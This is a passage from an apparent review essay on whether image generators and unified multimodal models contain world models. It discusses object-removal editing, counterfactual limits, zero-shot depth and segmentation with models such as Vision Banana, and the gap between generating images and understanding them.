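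Most editors did best on single steps and worse when they had to reach the final state in one go. ChronoEdit, which builds on a video generator, had the highest overall score, narrowly ahead of the closed editor Seedream 4.0. These cases mostly test predicting what happens next, which is harder for a model trained only on still pictures, so a low score is weaker evidence about whether it can work out where a shadow belongs. The scores are also somewhat rough, because GPT-4o's rankings for physical plausibility agreed only moderately with people's (a rank correlation of 0.56 at best, where 1 is perfect agreement).

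In another 35 "anti-physics" cases, the request states a rule that contradicts experience, and the editor has to show what would follow from it. These cases are meant to separate reasoning from habit, because an editor that has only learned that knives cut apples will draw a cut apple whatever the rule says. Guo and colleagues found that neither open nor closed editors handled these cases reliably.

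Failing an anti-physics request is weaker evidence against a world model than it may seem. Counterfactual consistency only requires a model to handle changed facts, such as a removed lamp, under the usual laws of light. An anti-physics request is harder because it changes a law. A graphics engine that renders excellent shadows would also fail if asked to bend light around corners, unless a programmer changed its code.

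### What photographs leave undetermined

Even a perfect model of ordinary data may lack the information needed for a counterfactual. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves this for models that predict the outcomes of actions. Its main example is a boat steered on a chosen heading while a hidden current pushes it. The data contain many boats and headings, but never the same boat on two headings in the same current.

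The proof's simplest case uses a hidden number U, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the boat takes the first heading, it ends up at position U. There are two possible worlds for the second heading:

World 1: the boat ends up at U

World 2: the boat ends up at 1 − U

In both worlds, each heading sends boats to every position between 0 and 1 equally often, so the data look identical. But suppose a boat takes the first heading and ends up at 0.9. With the second heading, it would have reached 0.9 in World 1 and 0.1 in World 2. We can't tell the worlds apart by collecting more data of the same kind or using a larger network.

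This result doesn't directly cover still pictures, because it requires an action and a next state that depends partly on a hidden disturbance. Taking a photograph is also nearly deterministic once the whole scene is fixed, so a picture of a lit table has no equivalent of a new current.

Still pictures have a similar problem, however, because a photograph doesn't reveal the whole scene or what caused what. Pan and Bareinboim proved that pictures and labels almost never determine a counterfactual picture. In a simplified version of their example, 40% of old people and 20% of young people have grey hair. How likely is it that a young man without grey hair would have it if he were old? Three models fit the same pictures equally well:

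- Ageing gives people a fresh 40% chance of grey hair, whatever their hair was like when they were young. The answer is 40%.
- Some people, 20% of the total, have grey hair at any age. The others have a 25% chance of going grey when they age. The total for old people is still 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.25 = 40%, but the answer for this man is 25%.
- Age has no effect on hair. A hidden factor makes some people both older and more likely to be grey. The answer is 0%.

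Knowing that age affects hair colour rules out the last model but not the other two. This is why even a correct diagram of causes isn't enough, as Pan and Bareinboim found.

These theorems limit what the data guarantee, but a network could still happen to learn the right consequences of an edit. They matter more for predicting whether a particular man would go grey, which depends on hidden facts about him, than for predicting a lamp's reflection, because mirrors follow the same rule in every photograph. A rule that kept an object's reflection after the object was removed would be complicated, so a network that favours simple rules is somewhat less likely to learn it. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect every edit of a lamp to fail, but they do show that a generator's success at matching photographs can't by itself establish that its edits are right.

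Additional structure can fill the gap in dynamics too. *Counterfactual World Models* shows that when actions and disturbances act as separate forces, a good approximation over short times is

counterfactual outcome = observed outcome + predicted outcome of the other action − predicted outcome of the actual action

In four simulated environments, this correction raised the share of variation the models explained from 38–46% to 86–96%, without retraining. The models lacked information about the disturbance, and the observed outcome supplied it.

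### Photographs before and after a removal

The most direct way to supply the missing information is to photograph a real scene before and after changing it. For *ObjectDrop* (Winter, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), professional photographers put a camera on a tripod, photographed a scene, removed one object without changing anything else, and photographed the scene again. This carries out Pearl's procedure in the real world, where the background facts stay fixed because the rest of the room stays the same. The researchers collected 2,500 pairs and trained a diffusion model, similar in design to Stable Diffusion XL, to produce the second photograph from the first and an outline of the object.

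Before this training, the model could only do inpainting, which means filling in a missing region so that it fits the rest of the picture. When Winter and colleagues asked this version to fill the region of an object, it replaced the object with a similar one, and the shadows and reflections stayed. They explain this with the probability that inpainting models learn:

P(missing pixels | remaining pixels)

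If the lamp's shadow and reflection are still visible, the most probable way to fill the covered area is with another lamp. Covering them too avoids this problem but also hides parts of the scene that the model should preserve.

The untrained editor filled the gap with what was likely to be there, given the lamp-shaped shadow. It had apparently learned the link between objects and their effects, though an association between patterns of pixels could produce the same result. But it had no way to treat the lamp as absent and recompute its shadow. In Pearl's terms, it could do something like the first step but not the second.

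Results began to look good after training on about 1,000 pairs, and the trained model could remove buildings and other objects too large for a photographer to move when making the pairs. On 100 new pairs, its PSNR was 23.2 decibels, compared with 21.2 for the inpainting model. In a study, 50 participants preferred its removals to those of the general editor Emu Edit 64% of the time. The same method also improved the public Stable Diffusion inpainting model.

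Adding objects was harder than removing them, and the 2,500 pairs were not enough to teach the model to add an object with a convincing shadow and reflection. Winter and colleagues suspect that creating these effects is more complex than removing them. That seems plausible, because a photograph with a lamp in it already shows the lamp's shadow, so a model can remove the shadow by continuing the surrounding surface across the dark patch. To add a lamp, the model has to work out the shadow from the direction of the light, the lamp's shape and the surface beneath it.

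They got around the shortage by using the removal model to make more data:

1. They selected 700,000 suitable pictures from a collection of 14 million.
2. The removal model deleted one object from each picture, along with its shadow and reflection.
3. They discarded about half of the pictures, in which the object had little effect on its surroundings.
4. They pasted each object back without its effects, and trained a second model to turn the result into the original picture.

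This produced 350,000 examples, 140 times the number of real pairs. The researchers then trained the second model further on the real pairs. In 50 pictures unlike those in the training data, participants preferred its insertions to those of an earlier method, AnyDoor, 95% of the time. But Winter and colleagues acknowledge that the model can still produce realistic-looking shadows that point in the wrong direction, because it doesn't have perfect information about the 3D scene and its lighting.

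### A learned skill or a model of the scene?

The model had probably learned something useful about shadows before it was trained on the pairs, since 2,500 photographs seem too few to teach a network about the shadows of buildings from scratch. This is evidence against the explanation that the pairs taught it only to "erase the dark patch next to the object". They may mainly have taught it which task to perform.

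However, nobody has run a control to test how much the generator had already learned about shadows before *ObjectDrop* fine-tuned it. Researchers could train the same generator on pairs that follow a false rule of similar complexity, in which removing an object also removes its neighbour's shadow but leaves the object's own shadow. If the generator learned this rule from 2,500 pairs just as easily, its quick learning in *ObjectDrop* would show only that it had good features for finding shadows. If the false rule took far more examples, the generator was probably already biased toward the real one.

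A later editor offers a hint in favour of the skill account. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CrimEdit*, trained one model for both removal and insertion, and let the user set the strength w of an object's effects. During insertion, each denoising step uses

(1 + w)·i − w·r

where i is the model's noise prediction for insertion and r its prediction for removal. If i is 0.6 and r is 0.2 at some spot, w = 0 gives 0.6 and w = 1 gives 1.0. Turning up w can give the new object a stronger shadow while the other shadows stay as they were. In a real scene, the light would determine all of them together. Still, this is only weak evidence, because the dial deliberately exaggerates the model's prediction. At w = 0, the model might still choose the shadow that best fits the scene.

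Another approach gets its pairs from a graphics engine. Li, Wicks and colleagues (2026), in *SceneForge*, built editable 3D rooms, deleted objects from the scene files and rendered each room again. The engine recalculated the shadows, reflections and newly visible surfaces, so the pairs contain no accidental changes. They then gave Qwen-Image-Edit the same amount of extra training on different sets of pairs. The table shows the PSNR of the resulting removals:

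| Test set | 30,000 public pairs | About 16,500 rendered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered rooms, one camera | 33.4 | 38.3 |
| Rendered rooms, several cameras | 30.5 | 34.7 |
| RORem | 19.5 | 20.3 |
| RemovalBench | 26.3 | 28.8 |

The large gains on rendered rooms are unsurprising because the same engine produced those pictures and the training data. The smaller gains on the two outside test sets are better evidence that an editor can learn something general from consistent pairs. However, the graphics engine used a model of the scene to produce those pairs. The results show that an editor can learn to imitate some of the engine's output, but they don't show that the editor now contains a similar model.

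Pairs with less reliable contents seem to help less. *PICABench* used a video generator to make about 105,000 pairs from the first and last frames of short clips. Training on these raised accuracy by only 1.7 points for FLUX.1 Kontext and 3.8 for Qwen-Image-Edit, and training on 400,000 pairs from real videos made FLUX.1 Kontext slightly worse. One likely reason, which Winter and colleagues had warned about, is that the camera and other objects often move during a video too, so an editor trained on such pairs can't easily tell which changes belong to the edit.

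### Not met, but closer with training

Image generators do not yet meet the criterion of counterfactual consistency. A generator trained only to make or complete pictures tends to treat a leftover shadow as evidence that the object is still there. Editors with further training can remove many objects along with their effects, so they do much better than a program that stitches patches together. They are less reliable at producing new shadows. The best score on light propagation in *PICABench* is 63%, far below what a graphics engine would achieve.

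Generators don't yet meet this criterion, because the right consequences follow too unreliably when one thing changes. These failures don't prove that generators lack scene information, since Chen and colleagues' edits to Stable Diffusion's activations sometimes had realistic effects that nobody had specified. The gains from explicit requests and from a few thousand before-and-after pairs also suggest that generators have learned more about the effects of objects than their ordinary edits show.

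## Can the model answer questions it was not trained on?

Image generators can, to some extent, answer questions they were not trained on. The best ones can outline an object described in a prompt and draw a rough depth map, apparently without special training. With further training, they rival specialist vision systems. But it is often unclear whether a question was new to the model, or how much of the answer came from the further training.

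The fifth criterion, support for novel inferences, requires one internal state to serve many queries, including ones the model was not trained on. A graphics engine's scene file can do this, because each new question needs only a short program that reads the same file. A system that had learned each answer as a separate skill would need new examples for every new question. *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (2025) makes this a defining feature of a true world model, which "can be prompted to perform tasks it was not explicitly trained for".

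The amount of new training that a question requires is therefore a rough measure of what the model already had:

| New training | How researchers get the answer | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| None | They compare the model's normal outputs for different inputs | The model had the information in usable form |
| A prompt | They ask for the answer as a picture | The same, unless training included such requests |
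| Light tuning | They train a small adapter or add a few examples | Useful information was probably available |
| Full retraining | They update the whole network for the new task | The model was a good starting point |

The small adapters that recovered depth from Stable Diffusion count as light tuning. Full retraining is also common. According to *Marigold V2* (2026), supervised fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) is still the main way to turn an image generator into a depth estimator.

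### Comparing captions by their denoising errors

A diffusion model can classify photographs with no new training at all. Two papers from 2023 showed how: *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* and Clark and Jaini's *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*. The method relies on Bayes' rule. If x is a photograph and c is a caption, then

p(c | x) = p(x | c) p(c) / p(x)

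If all the captions are equally likely beforehand, the best one is the caption that makes the photograph most probable. A diffusion model doesn't output this probability, but its average denoising error is a stand-in for it. Roughly speaking, the more a caption helps the network to remove noise from a photograph, the better it fits. The procedure has four steps:

1. Mix the photograph with random noise.
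2. Run the network on the mixture once with each caption.
3. Measure the squared error of each prediction.
4. Repeat this with many noise arrays and noise levels, and choose the caption with the lowest average error.

Each caption has to be tested with the same noise. Suppose the errors for "a cat" and "a dog" are 0.310 and 0.312 with one noise array, and 0.180 and 0.183 with another. "A cat" has the lower error both times. But if "a cat" had been tested only with the first array and "a dog" only with the second, "a dog" would have had a much lower error, because the second array happened to be easier.

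In early results, Stable Diffusion correctly classified about 60% of photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. That was similar to a small version of CLIP and well below the best CLIP-style networks. Clark and Jaini found that Google's Imagen could match colours to objects, which CLIP failed to do. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025), a broader study, found that success depends on how similar the test pictures are to those the model generates, and on how much weight the classifier gives each noise level.

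Nobody trained these models to classify, so using them as classifiers is a novel inference. It is fairly close to their training, though, because they learned how captions relate to pictures, and the classifier uses that relation in reverse. The method can only rank captions it is given. It could compare "a car in front of a lamp post" with "a car behind a lamp post", but it can't produce a depth map.

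### Asking by changing the input

*Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (Bear, Feigelis and colleagues, 2023) reports a wider range of answers from a network that predicts video frames. During training, the network received one complete frame and about 1% of the patches of a slightly later frame, and had to predict the rest of that frame. To do this well, it had to infer from a few patches how whole objects had moved.

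To ask how a surface moves, the researchers put a small coloured mark on it in the first frame. They then compared the network's prediction with the one it made without the mark:

motion at i = (place where the two predictions differ most) − i

If the mark is at pixel (100, 60) and the predictions differ most at (112, 60), the marked piece of surface has moved 12 pixels to the right. If the mark disappears, something has probably covered the surface.

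The same network can outline objects in a still photograph. The researchers copied one patch of the photograph to a slightly different position in an otherwise hidden second frame. The network then predicted the rest of that frame, and the researchers counted whatever moved with the patch as part of the same object. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) describes a similar way to get relative depth by measuring how far each point shifts between a left and a right view, since nearer points shift further.

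This comes very close to meeting the criterion, because a single predictor answers several questions that nobody trained it to answer. This ability also depends on the right kind of training, and learning to predict missing pixels is evidently not enough. In *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling*, Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried the same method on VideoMAE, a similar network that had learned to fill in patches hidden at random throughout a video. When they moved a patch, VideoMAE did not produce a coherent moving object, so they could not extract any outlines.

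These predictors learned from real motion and are not text-to-image models. Their success shows that pixel prediction can lead to a flexible model of a scene, but it does not show that a generator trained on still pictures has one. Later versions produce sharp predictions instead of blurry averages, and *FlowBench* (2026) describes one that also handles language.

### Asking for the answer as a picture

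The simplest way to question an image generator is to give it a photograph and ask for a depth map. In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, Di, Wang and Xie (2026) did this with several generators, without training them further. They also asked for masks, in which the model paints the requested object white and everything else black.

The table shows some of the results. Depth error is the average error as a percentage of the true distance, in photographs of rooms. The mask scores give the area two outlines share as a percentage of the area they cover together, so 100 is a perfect match. "Reasoning" queries describe an object indirectly, for instance by its use.

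| System | Depth error | Masks, reasoning queries | Masks, manga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 12.3% | 70.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 11.2% | 41.6 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-Edit-2511 | 5.6% | 25.2 | 13.0 |
| FLUX.2-dev | No valid maps | 21.8 | 9.2 |
| Best specialist | 4.5% | 62.5 | 18.0 |

Nano Banana Pro's masks are impressive, especially for manga. Google has not disclosed the model's training data, which may have included segmentation masks, but as Di and colleagues argue, probably few of them were of manga. Results on the reasoning queries are harder to interpret, because those queries also test whether the system understands the sentence.

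The depth maps were much less accurate than those from a specialist model, even after the researchers rescaled and shifted each map to best fit the measured distances. Qwen-Edit did far better, but its developers had trained it to estimate depth. No generator produced reliable surface normals. Some drew maps with plausible colours, but the colours represented the wrong directions.

A model may answer badly even when it has the information. In a smaller test, GPT-Image-2's score for masks rose from 25 to 53 when the prompt specified a white object on a black background. Older OpenAI models often redrew the whole scene, so their answers no longer lined up with the photograph. In both cases the models failed to follow the required format, and further training might correct this without teaching them anything about the scene.

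### Vision Banana

Gabeur and colleagues trained Nano Banana Pro further with this aim, producing Vision Banana. The new model answers every question by drawing a picture that a program can convert back into numbers. For segmentation, a user might prompt it to color the car pure yellow, and the program then finds the yellow pixels.

Depth is harder because distances have no upper limit, while colours do. Gabeur and colleagues first convert a distance d in metres into a number between 0 and 1. With their settings, the formula is

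f(d) = 1 − 1/(1 + d/10)²

A car at 4 metres gets the number 0.49, and one at 8 metres gets 0.69. Houses at 40 and 80 metres get 0.96 and 0.99, so most of the range covers nearby things. Each number then corresponds to a colour on a path from black to white that runs through several bright colours. Reversing both steps turns the drawn colours back into metres.

The table compares Vision Banana with leading specialist systems. None of these systems had been trained on the test datasets, except Lotus-2, which had been trained on one of the four used for surface normals. The depth score is the share of pixels where the estimated depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, which for a car at 4 metres means between 3.2 and 5 metres. The overlap scores for the three segmentation tasks are calculated in much the same way as those described earlier.

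| Task | Vision Banana | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Depth in metres, four datasets | 0.929 | 0.918 (Depth Anything 3) |
| Surface normals, four datasets (error) | 18.9° | 19.6° (Lotus-2) |
| Labelling every pixel of a street scene (Cityscapes) | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) |
| Segmenting a described object | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with a language model) |
| Segmentation from reasoning queries | 79.3 | 77.0 (SAM 3 with a language model) |

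SAM 3 is a specialist segmentation network. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, rewrote each reasoning query as a plain description for Vision Banana.

The averages for depth and surface normals make Vision Banana's lead in 3D look bigger than it is. Both leads depend on one indoor dataset, DIODE-Indoor. Depth Anything 3 had better depth scores on two of the other three datasets, and Lotus-2 had lower errors for normals on all three. On nuScenes, a driving dataset that is not part of the four-dataset average, Vision Banana scored 0.643 for depth, compared with 0.840 for the specialist UniK3D. It is still remarkable that one model can do all of these tasks about as well as specialists. Unlike Depth Anything 3, it also works without information about the camera.

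Vision Banana also kept its original ability to generate and edit images. People preferred its generated images to Nano Banana Pro's 53.5% of the time, and its edits 47.8% of the time.

### Was the knowledge already there?

Gabeur and colleagues conclude that Nano Banana Pro already had the necessary representations and that tuning only made them usable. This is plausible for segmentation, but the case is weaker for 3D.

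The tuning data consisted of web photographs labelled by Google's own vision models and computer-generated scenes with exact depth and surface normals. None of it came from the benchmarks' training sets. The researchers mixed it into the original training data "at a very low ratio", but they don't say how many examples they used. A low ratio can still mean a lot of data, since one example in a thousand would be ten million in a run of ten billion.

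At least part of the depth result probably came from tuning, because photographs alone don't determine distances in metres. The base model could have learned that cars are larger than dogs and that distant things look small, but it probably needed the computer-generated scenes to learn how to convert these sizes into a code for metres.

Vision Banana and its base model, Nano Banana Pro, were tested in separate studies with different prompts and test samples, so their scores are only roughly comparable. Nano Banana Pro scored 70.2 on reasoning queries without tuning, so it already had much of the ability behind Vision Banana's 79.3. For depth in rooms, the error fell from 12.3% to 8.1%. The real improvement is larger, because the untuned model's depth maps had been fitted to the correct answers and Vision Banana's had not. For surface normals, the base model's answers were unusable.

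*Open Vision Banana* (Jadon, Pariza and colleagues, 2026), an open replication, shows how much the base model matters. It applied a similar recipe to FLUX.2 Klein, using 2.1 million public training pairs. On reasoning queries that a language model had simplified, the smaller version of Klein scored 24 before tuning and 68 afterwards. On Cityscapes, the larger version averaged 65.6 with a single answer per photograph. Combining 20 answers per photograph raised its score to 73.9, above Vision Banana's.

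Jadon and colleagues tuned the model extensively, updating every weight in the transformer and showing it about 19 million examples, counting repeats. Their measurements suggest that the training taught the model more than an answer format.

Some of the improvement came from learning the output format. After 12,500 of the 100,000 steps, the larger model scored 51 on Cityscapes. When the researchers corrected the label of each region it had drawn, the score rose to 84. The model could therefore outline regions accurately before it could reliably paint them in the requested colours. But by then it had seen 2.4 million examples, so this doesn't show that it could outline them before tuning.

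Other results are harder to explain as the model only learning a new output format. Jadon and colleagues used the model's activations to match points between different views of the same room, a task that doesn't involve drawing an answer. Tuning raised the matching score from 27.6 to 40.7 for the smaller model and from 25.6 to 30.5 for the larger one. In a shorter experiment, they retrained only the last four blocks of the network, and its surface normals were off by 35 degrees. Retraining the whole transformer reduced the error to 19 degrees. If only the output format had needed to change, retraining the last few blocks might have been enough.

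The most useful missing comparison is with a network that learned from the same pictures without generating any, and was then tuned on the same vision examples for the same amount of training. If it did as well as Vision Banana, learning to generate pictures would not be the reason for Vision Banana's success. Gabeur and colleagues did not run this comparison, and neither did Jadon and colleagues in their main experiments.

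The nearest substitute is the depth estimator based on DINOv3, which doesn't generate images. Its developers trained only a separate depth reader, using computer-generated scenes. *DINOv3* reports that the resulting system set new records for relative depth on almost every measure. Training on such scenes can therefore produce excellent depth estimates from a non-generative network too. However, the comparison with Vision Banana isn't fair, because this reader was built for depth and didn't have to estimate distances in metres.

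This matters more for claims that generation is a uniquely good way to learn about the world than for the criterion itself, since two different kinds of training could both produce a usable model of a scene. Either way, depth is no longer a novel question for a model trained to estimate it. Vision Banana showed better evidence of novel inference when it combined skills in ways its tuning had not covered. For example, it could separate crescent-shaped croissants from other croissants and give each one its own colour, although the tuning examples for that task had not included such free-form descriptions.

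### Building 3D scenes from flat pictures

A more demanding question is what a scene looks like from somewhere else. Erkoç, Dai and Nießner (2026), in *WorldAgents*, used 2D image generators to build scenes that a viewer can move through, and concluded that the generators "encapsulate a grasp of 3D worlds". Their system works in a loop:

1. The generator draws a first view from the user's prompt.
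2. A language model that can interpret pictures, called the director, describes what should appear further to the right or left.
3. AnySplat, a separate network, builds a 3D reconstruction from the views so far and renders it from the next camera position. This leaves gaps where no earlier view showed the scene.
4. The generator fills the gaps.
5. Another such model, the verifier, checks the new view for visible faults and for consistency with the 3D reconstruction. If it rejects the view, the generator tries again.

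The process stops after 28 attempts at most, and AnySplat turns the accepted views into the final scene.

Erkoç and colleagues added the parts one at a time to measure how much each one contributed. The first score in the table measures how well views of the scene match the prompt, and the second estimates image quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | Match with the prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|
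| Generator alone | 19.1 | 0.60 |
| With verifier | 20.2 | 0.62 |
| With verifier and director | 21.8 | 0.69 |
| With verifier, director and gap filling | 26.8 | 0.89 |

The verifier and director together account for about a third of the improvement in the first score. The rest comes from gap filling, in which AnySplat supplies the geometry of everything already visible. When used alone, the generator had access to the earlier views, but it produced blurry scenes because its new views didn't fit together well.

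Neither score measures whether the scene is consistent in 3D. Sharp pictures of a kitchen could score well even if the table changed length from one view to the next. The results show that a generator can continue a scene plausibly when another network supplies the positions of the existing surfaces, but they are weak evidence that the generator has a 3D model of its own. A more direct measure would be the share of new views that fit the reconstruction at the first attempt, without AnySplat's rendering as a guide.

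In *Generation Models Know Space*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a model by comparing a network's activations for the same physical point in a room photographed from different positions. The activations were very similar in transformer-based video generators, but less similar in U-Nets, including Stable Diffusion. This fits the other evidence that still-image generators represent what is visible from one camera better than they represent a complete 3D world.

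### Combinations that training left out

Researchers can rarely prove that a question is new to a model trained on billions of pictures, so some train small generators on artificial worlds in which they control every example.

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained models on pictures of single objects that varied in shape, colour and size. The training data might include large red circles and objects that differ from them in only one property, such as large blue circles. The researchers then asked for combinations missing from the training data, such as small blue triangles. The models learned to draw many of these, starting with the combinations closest to the training examples.

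The ability often seemed to appear suddenly, but steady progress on separate properties can look like a jump when only fully correct pictures count. If a model gets each of three properties right half the time, independently, it gets all three right in 0.5³ = 12.5% of cases. If it gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all three right in 73% of cases.

*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) found that a model may be able to draw a new combination of features before it does so when prompted. The training images for one model included large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. At one stage of training, the prompt for a small blue circle still produced the wrong picture, but the same model produced the right one when the researchers altered its internal representation of the prompt. This is another reason not to treat a failed prompt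 as proof that a model lacks an ability.

These studies show that diffusion models can learn properties separately and recombine them, but this ability doesn't require a model of a 3D scene. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) tested whether models could draw more objects in a scene than they had seen together. Only some could. In those models, the prediction for each part of the picture depended mainly on nearby pixels and on the part of the request that concerned that location.

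That is an efficient way to put five objects in a picture after seeing at most three, but it is closer to the patch-based process proposed for small generators than to a graphics engine. It would fail where objects affect each other at a distance, such as when a new lamp changes the shadows across a room. Success with new combinations of shape, colour and size is therefore good evidence that a generator represents these factors separately, but only modest evidence that it has the kind of model that supports new conclusions about a scene.

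### Useful answers to questions that may not be new

Image generators partly meet this criterion. Without new training, they succeed most clearly at matching pictures with captions and, in the case of the strongest closed systems, at outlining objects in unusual kinds of pictures. Both tasks depend more on knowing what things are than on knowing how a scene is arranged. Untuned generators can also draw rough depth maps, but their developers' secrecy makes it hard to know whether they had already been trained on the task. None of the untuned generators Di and colleagues tested could reliably draw surface normals, which a complete model of the visible surfaces would contain.

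With enough tuning, the same generators can answer many more questions well. This makes it likely that they had general, reusable information about scenes before tuning, but it doesn't show how much of the final answer came from that information. A generator with fully public training data, such as i1, would allow a better test, because researchers could check that the data contained no depth maps or surface normals before asking the generator for them.

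## When the same model generates well and understands poorly

Some AI systems can draw a convincing street but give wrong answers to simple questions about it. These errors are usually weak evidence that the system drew the picture without a world model, because the part that draws may not share its information with the part that answers, and the two tasks may not be equally hard. In recent tests, though, models tend to answer questions better than they draw.

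### The generative AI paradox

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) gave the puzzle its first systematic form. A person who can paint a realistic street can almost always answer simple questions about it, and the paper's hypothesis is that generative models are different. Let g be a score for generating and u a score for understanding on the same task. If a person and a model have the same g, the hypothesis predicts that

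u(person) − u(model) > ε

where ε is a reasonably large margin. The model doesn't have to understand less than it generates. It only has to understand less than a person who generates equally well.

The researchers used two kinds of test. In selective tests, a system had to pick the right answer from several candidates, such as the picture that matches a caption. In interrogative tests, it had to answer questions about something an AI model had generated.

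In the language tests, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled both generation and understanding. On 10 of 13 datasets, at least one of them beat people at generating but did worse than people at selecting. In the picture tests, Midjourney drew all the pictures. CLIP and a similar network, OpenCLIP, selected pictures, while BLIP-2, Bing Chat and Bard answered questions about them. These systems did worse than people, and OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 100% to about 69% when the wrong pictures were only subtly wrong.

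The picture results therefore compare different systems. Even if Midjourney had contained a perfect model of 3D space, CLIP would have made the same mistakes. The researchers also didn't ask people to draw anything. They assumed, surely correctly, that an average person couldn't match Midjourney's style, but that doesn't show that Midjourney's pictures are more accurate. CLIP and OpenCLIP selected the right picture more often than Midjourney's pictures matched their prompts, so by accuracy the vision systems understood better than they generated.

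### What counts as one model

A fairer test needs a unified model, one system that both generates images and answers questions about them. Developers build such systems in several ways:

- *One shared transformer.* A single network handles both words and pictures. Janus-Pro predicts both piece by piece. ByteDance's BAGEL writes text that way but makes pictures by diffusion, and the two processes share attention layers.
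- *A language model joined to an image head.* The language model processes the prompt and passes its activations to a separate diffusion network. In BLIP3-o, a set of extra inputs called queries collects the information that the image network receives.
- *Separate systems behind one interface.* A language model writes a prompt and sends it to an image generator. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniG2U-Bench*, count these as unified only in a loose sense.

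A model's design determines what a gap between its generation and its understanding can show. *GIR-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2025) notes that UniWorld-V1 is built on a language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose weights were left unchanged. Any answer it gives about a street therefore comes from a network that never learned to draw one, and that answer, right or wrong, reveals nothing about what the image head represents.

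BAGEL is a better test case, but even BAGEL may process a photograph with two different encoders. Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Generation Knows* that many unified models answer questions using a CLIP-like encoder, which is good at capturing what things are, and generate images using a VAE, which preserves much more visual detail. One half of the model may therefore never receive information that the other half has.

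### Paired questions and a gap score

*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 646 questions that a model can answer in words or with a picture. In one, the model has to name or draw the animal that cancer researchers often use because of its genetic similarity to humans (a mouse). In another, it sees three ducks and two birds and has to swap the numbers. GPT-5-mini marked the answers right or wrong and agreed with people on 92% of 200 samples.

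The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the models. The last column is the product of the scores for words and pictures, which is the share of questions a model would get right both ways if its two abilities were unrelated.

| Model and type of question | Words | Picture | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, world knowledge | 88.2 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 51.6 |
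| BAGEL, reasoning | 35.7 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-Image-1, world knowledge | 95.9 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 65.2 |
| GPT-Image-1, reasoning | 73.0 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 40.9 |

BAGEL was hardly more likely to draw the right thing when it could name it, which is surprising if both abilities use the same knowledge. GPT-Image-1's two abilities coincided more often on the reasoning questions, but some questions are easy in either form, so even two unconnected systems would show some overlap. OpenAI's entry may have been two systems, since in the paper's illustrated examples GPT-5-mini wrote the answers and GPT-Image-1 drew the pictures.

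Wang and colleagues also calculate a single gap score. They first estimate a model's ability in words and in pictures, allowing for the difficulty of each form. If d is the difference between the two abilities, ignoring its sign, the basic gap is d/(1 + d). They then adjust it, using the share of questions that the model gets wrong both ways, F, and the share it gets right both ways, S. With their settings, this comes to

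k = d·e^(2F − 2S)

gap score = 100·k/(1 + k)

The adjustment is large. When d = 1, the basic score is 50. A model that gets 80% of the questions wrong both ways and 5% right both ways has k = e^1.5 = 4.5 and a gap score of 82. Swapping the two percentages gives k = 0.22 and a score of 18.

The gap score therefore partly measures how poorly a model performs. OneCAT, a small open model, got 9.0% of the counting questions right in words and 9.8% with pictures, but its gap score was 62. Calculated back from the formula, the score would have been about 25 without the adjustment.

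This matters for the paper's main trend, in which the gap widens and then narrows as models improve. OneCAT has an overall score of 55, BAGEL 72 and GPT-Image-1 51. Wang and colleagues suggest that weak models fail in both words and pictures, better ones improve in words first, and the best catch up in pictures. This is plausible, but the trend comes from comparing different models rather than following one as it improves. It also has exceptions. UniPic2, which they class as weak, has a slightly larger gap than Show-o2, which they class as moderate.

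A training experiment gives the explanation some support. Wang and colleagues retrained an open model, Show-o, on swapped labels, so that a microwave oven was labeled "rice cooker". In one run the model learned to name objects with the swapped labels, and in another it learned to draw objects from them. Naming accuracy reached about 0.8 within a few thousand steps, while drawing took much longer.

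### Teaching a fact in words and testing it in pictures

In those experiments, training on one task had little effect on the other. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models store separate knowledge for words and pictures. But the model may have learned only a new way of answering from the swapped labels, much as a person can play a game in which microwaves are called rice cookers without starting to draw microwaves differently.

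*Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Niu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem with UniSandbox, a set of tests that includes new facts about ten fictional people. One of them, Kaelorix, is a blond boy whose favourite fruit is the strawberry. The researchers trained the language side of each model on 40 written questions and answers per person, and continued only if the model could then answer every question correctly in text. They then asked the model for pictures, such as one of Kaelorix's favourite fruit. In a reverse test, the prompt described someone's attributes and the model had to draw the right person.

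| Model | Correct pictures from a name | Correct portraits from attributes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP3-o | 20% | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen-Image | 13% | 0% | 8% |
| BAGEL | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| Janus-Pro | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| BAGEL with written reasoning | 63% | 15% | 44% |

In the last row, BAGEL wrote out its reasoning before it drew. Once that text contained the word "strawberries", BAGEL only had to follow an ordinary request. It evidently had learned the fact and could draw the fruit, but it rarely connected the two without writing out its reasoning first. The reverse test stayed difficult. Language models that have learned "A is B" often can't infer "B is A" in text either, so that failure isn't specific to pictures.

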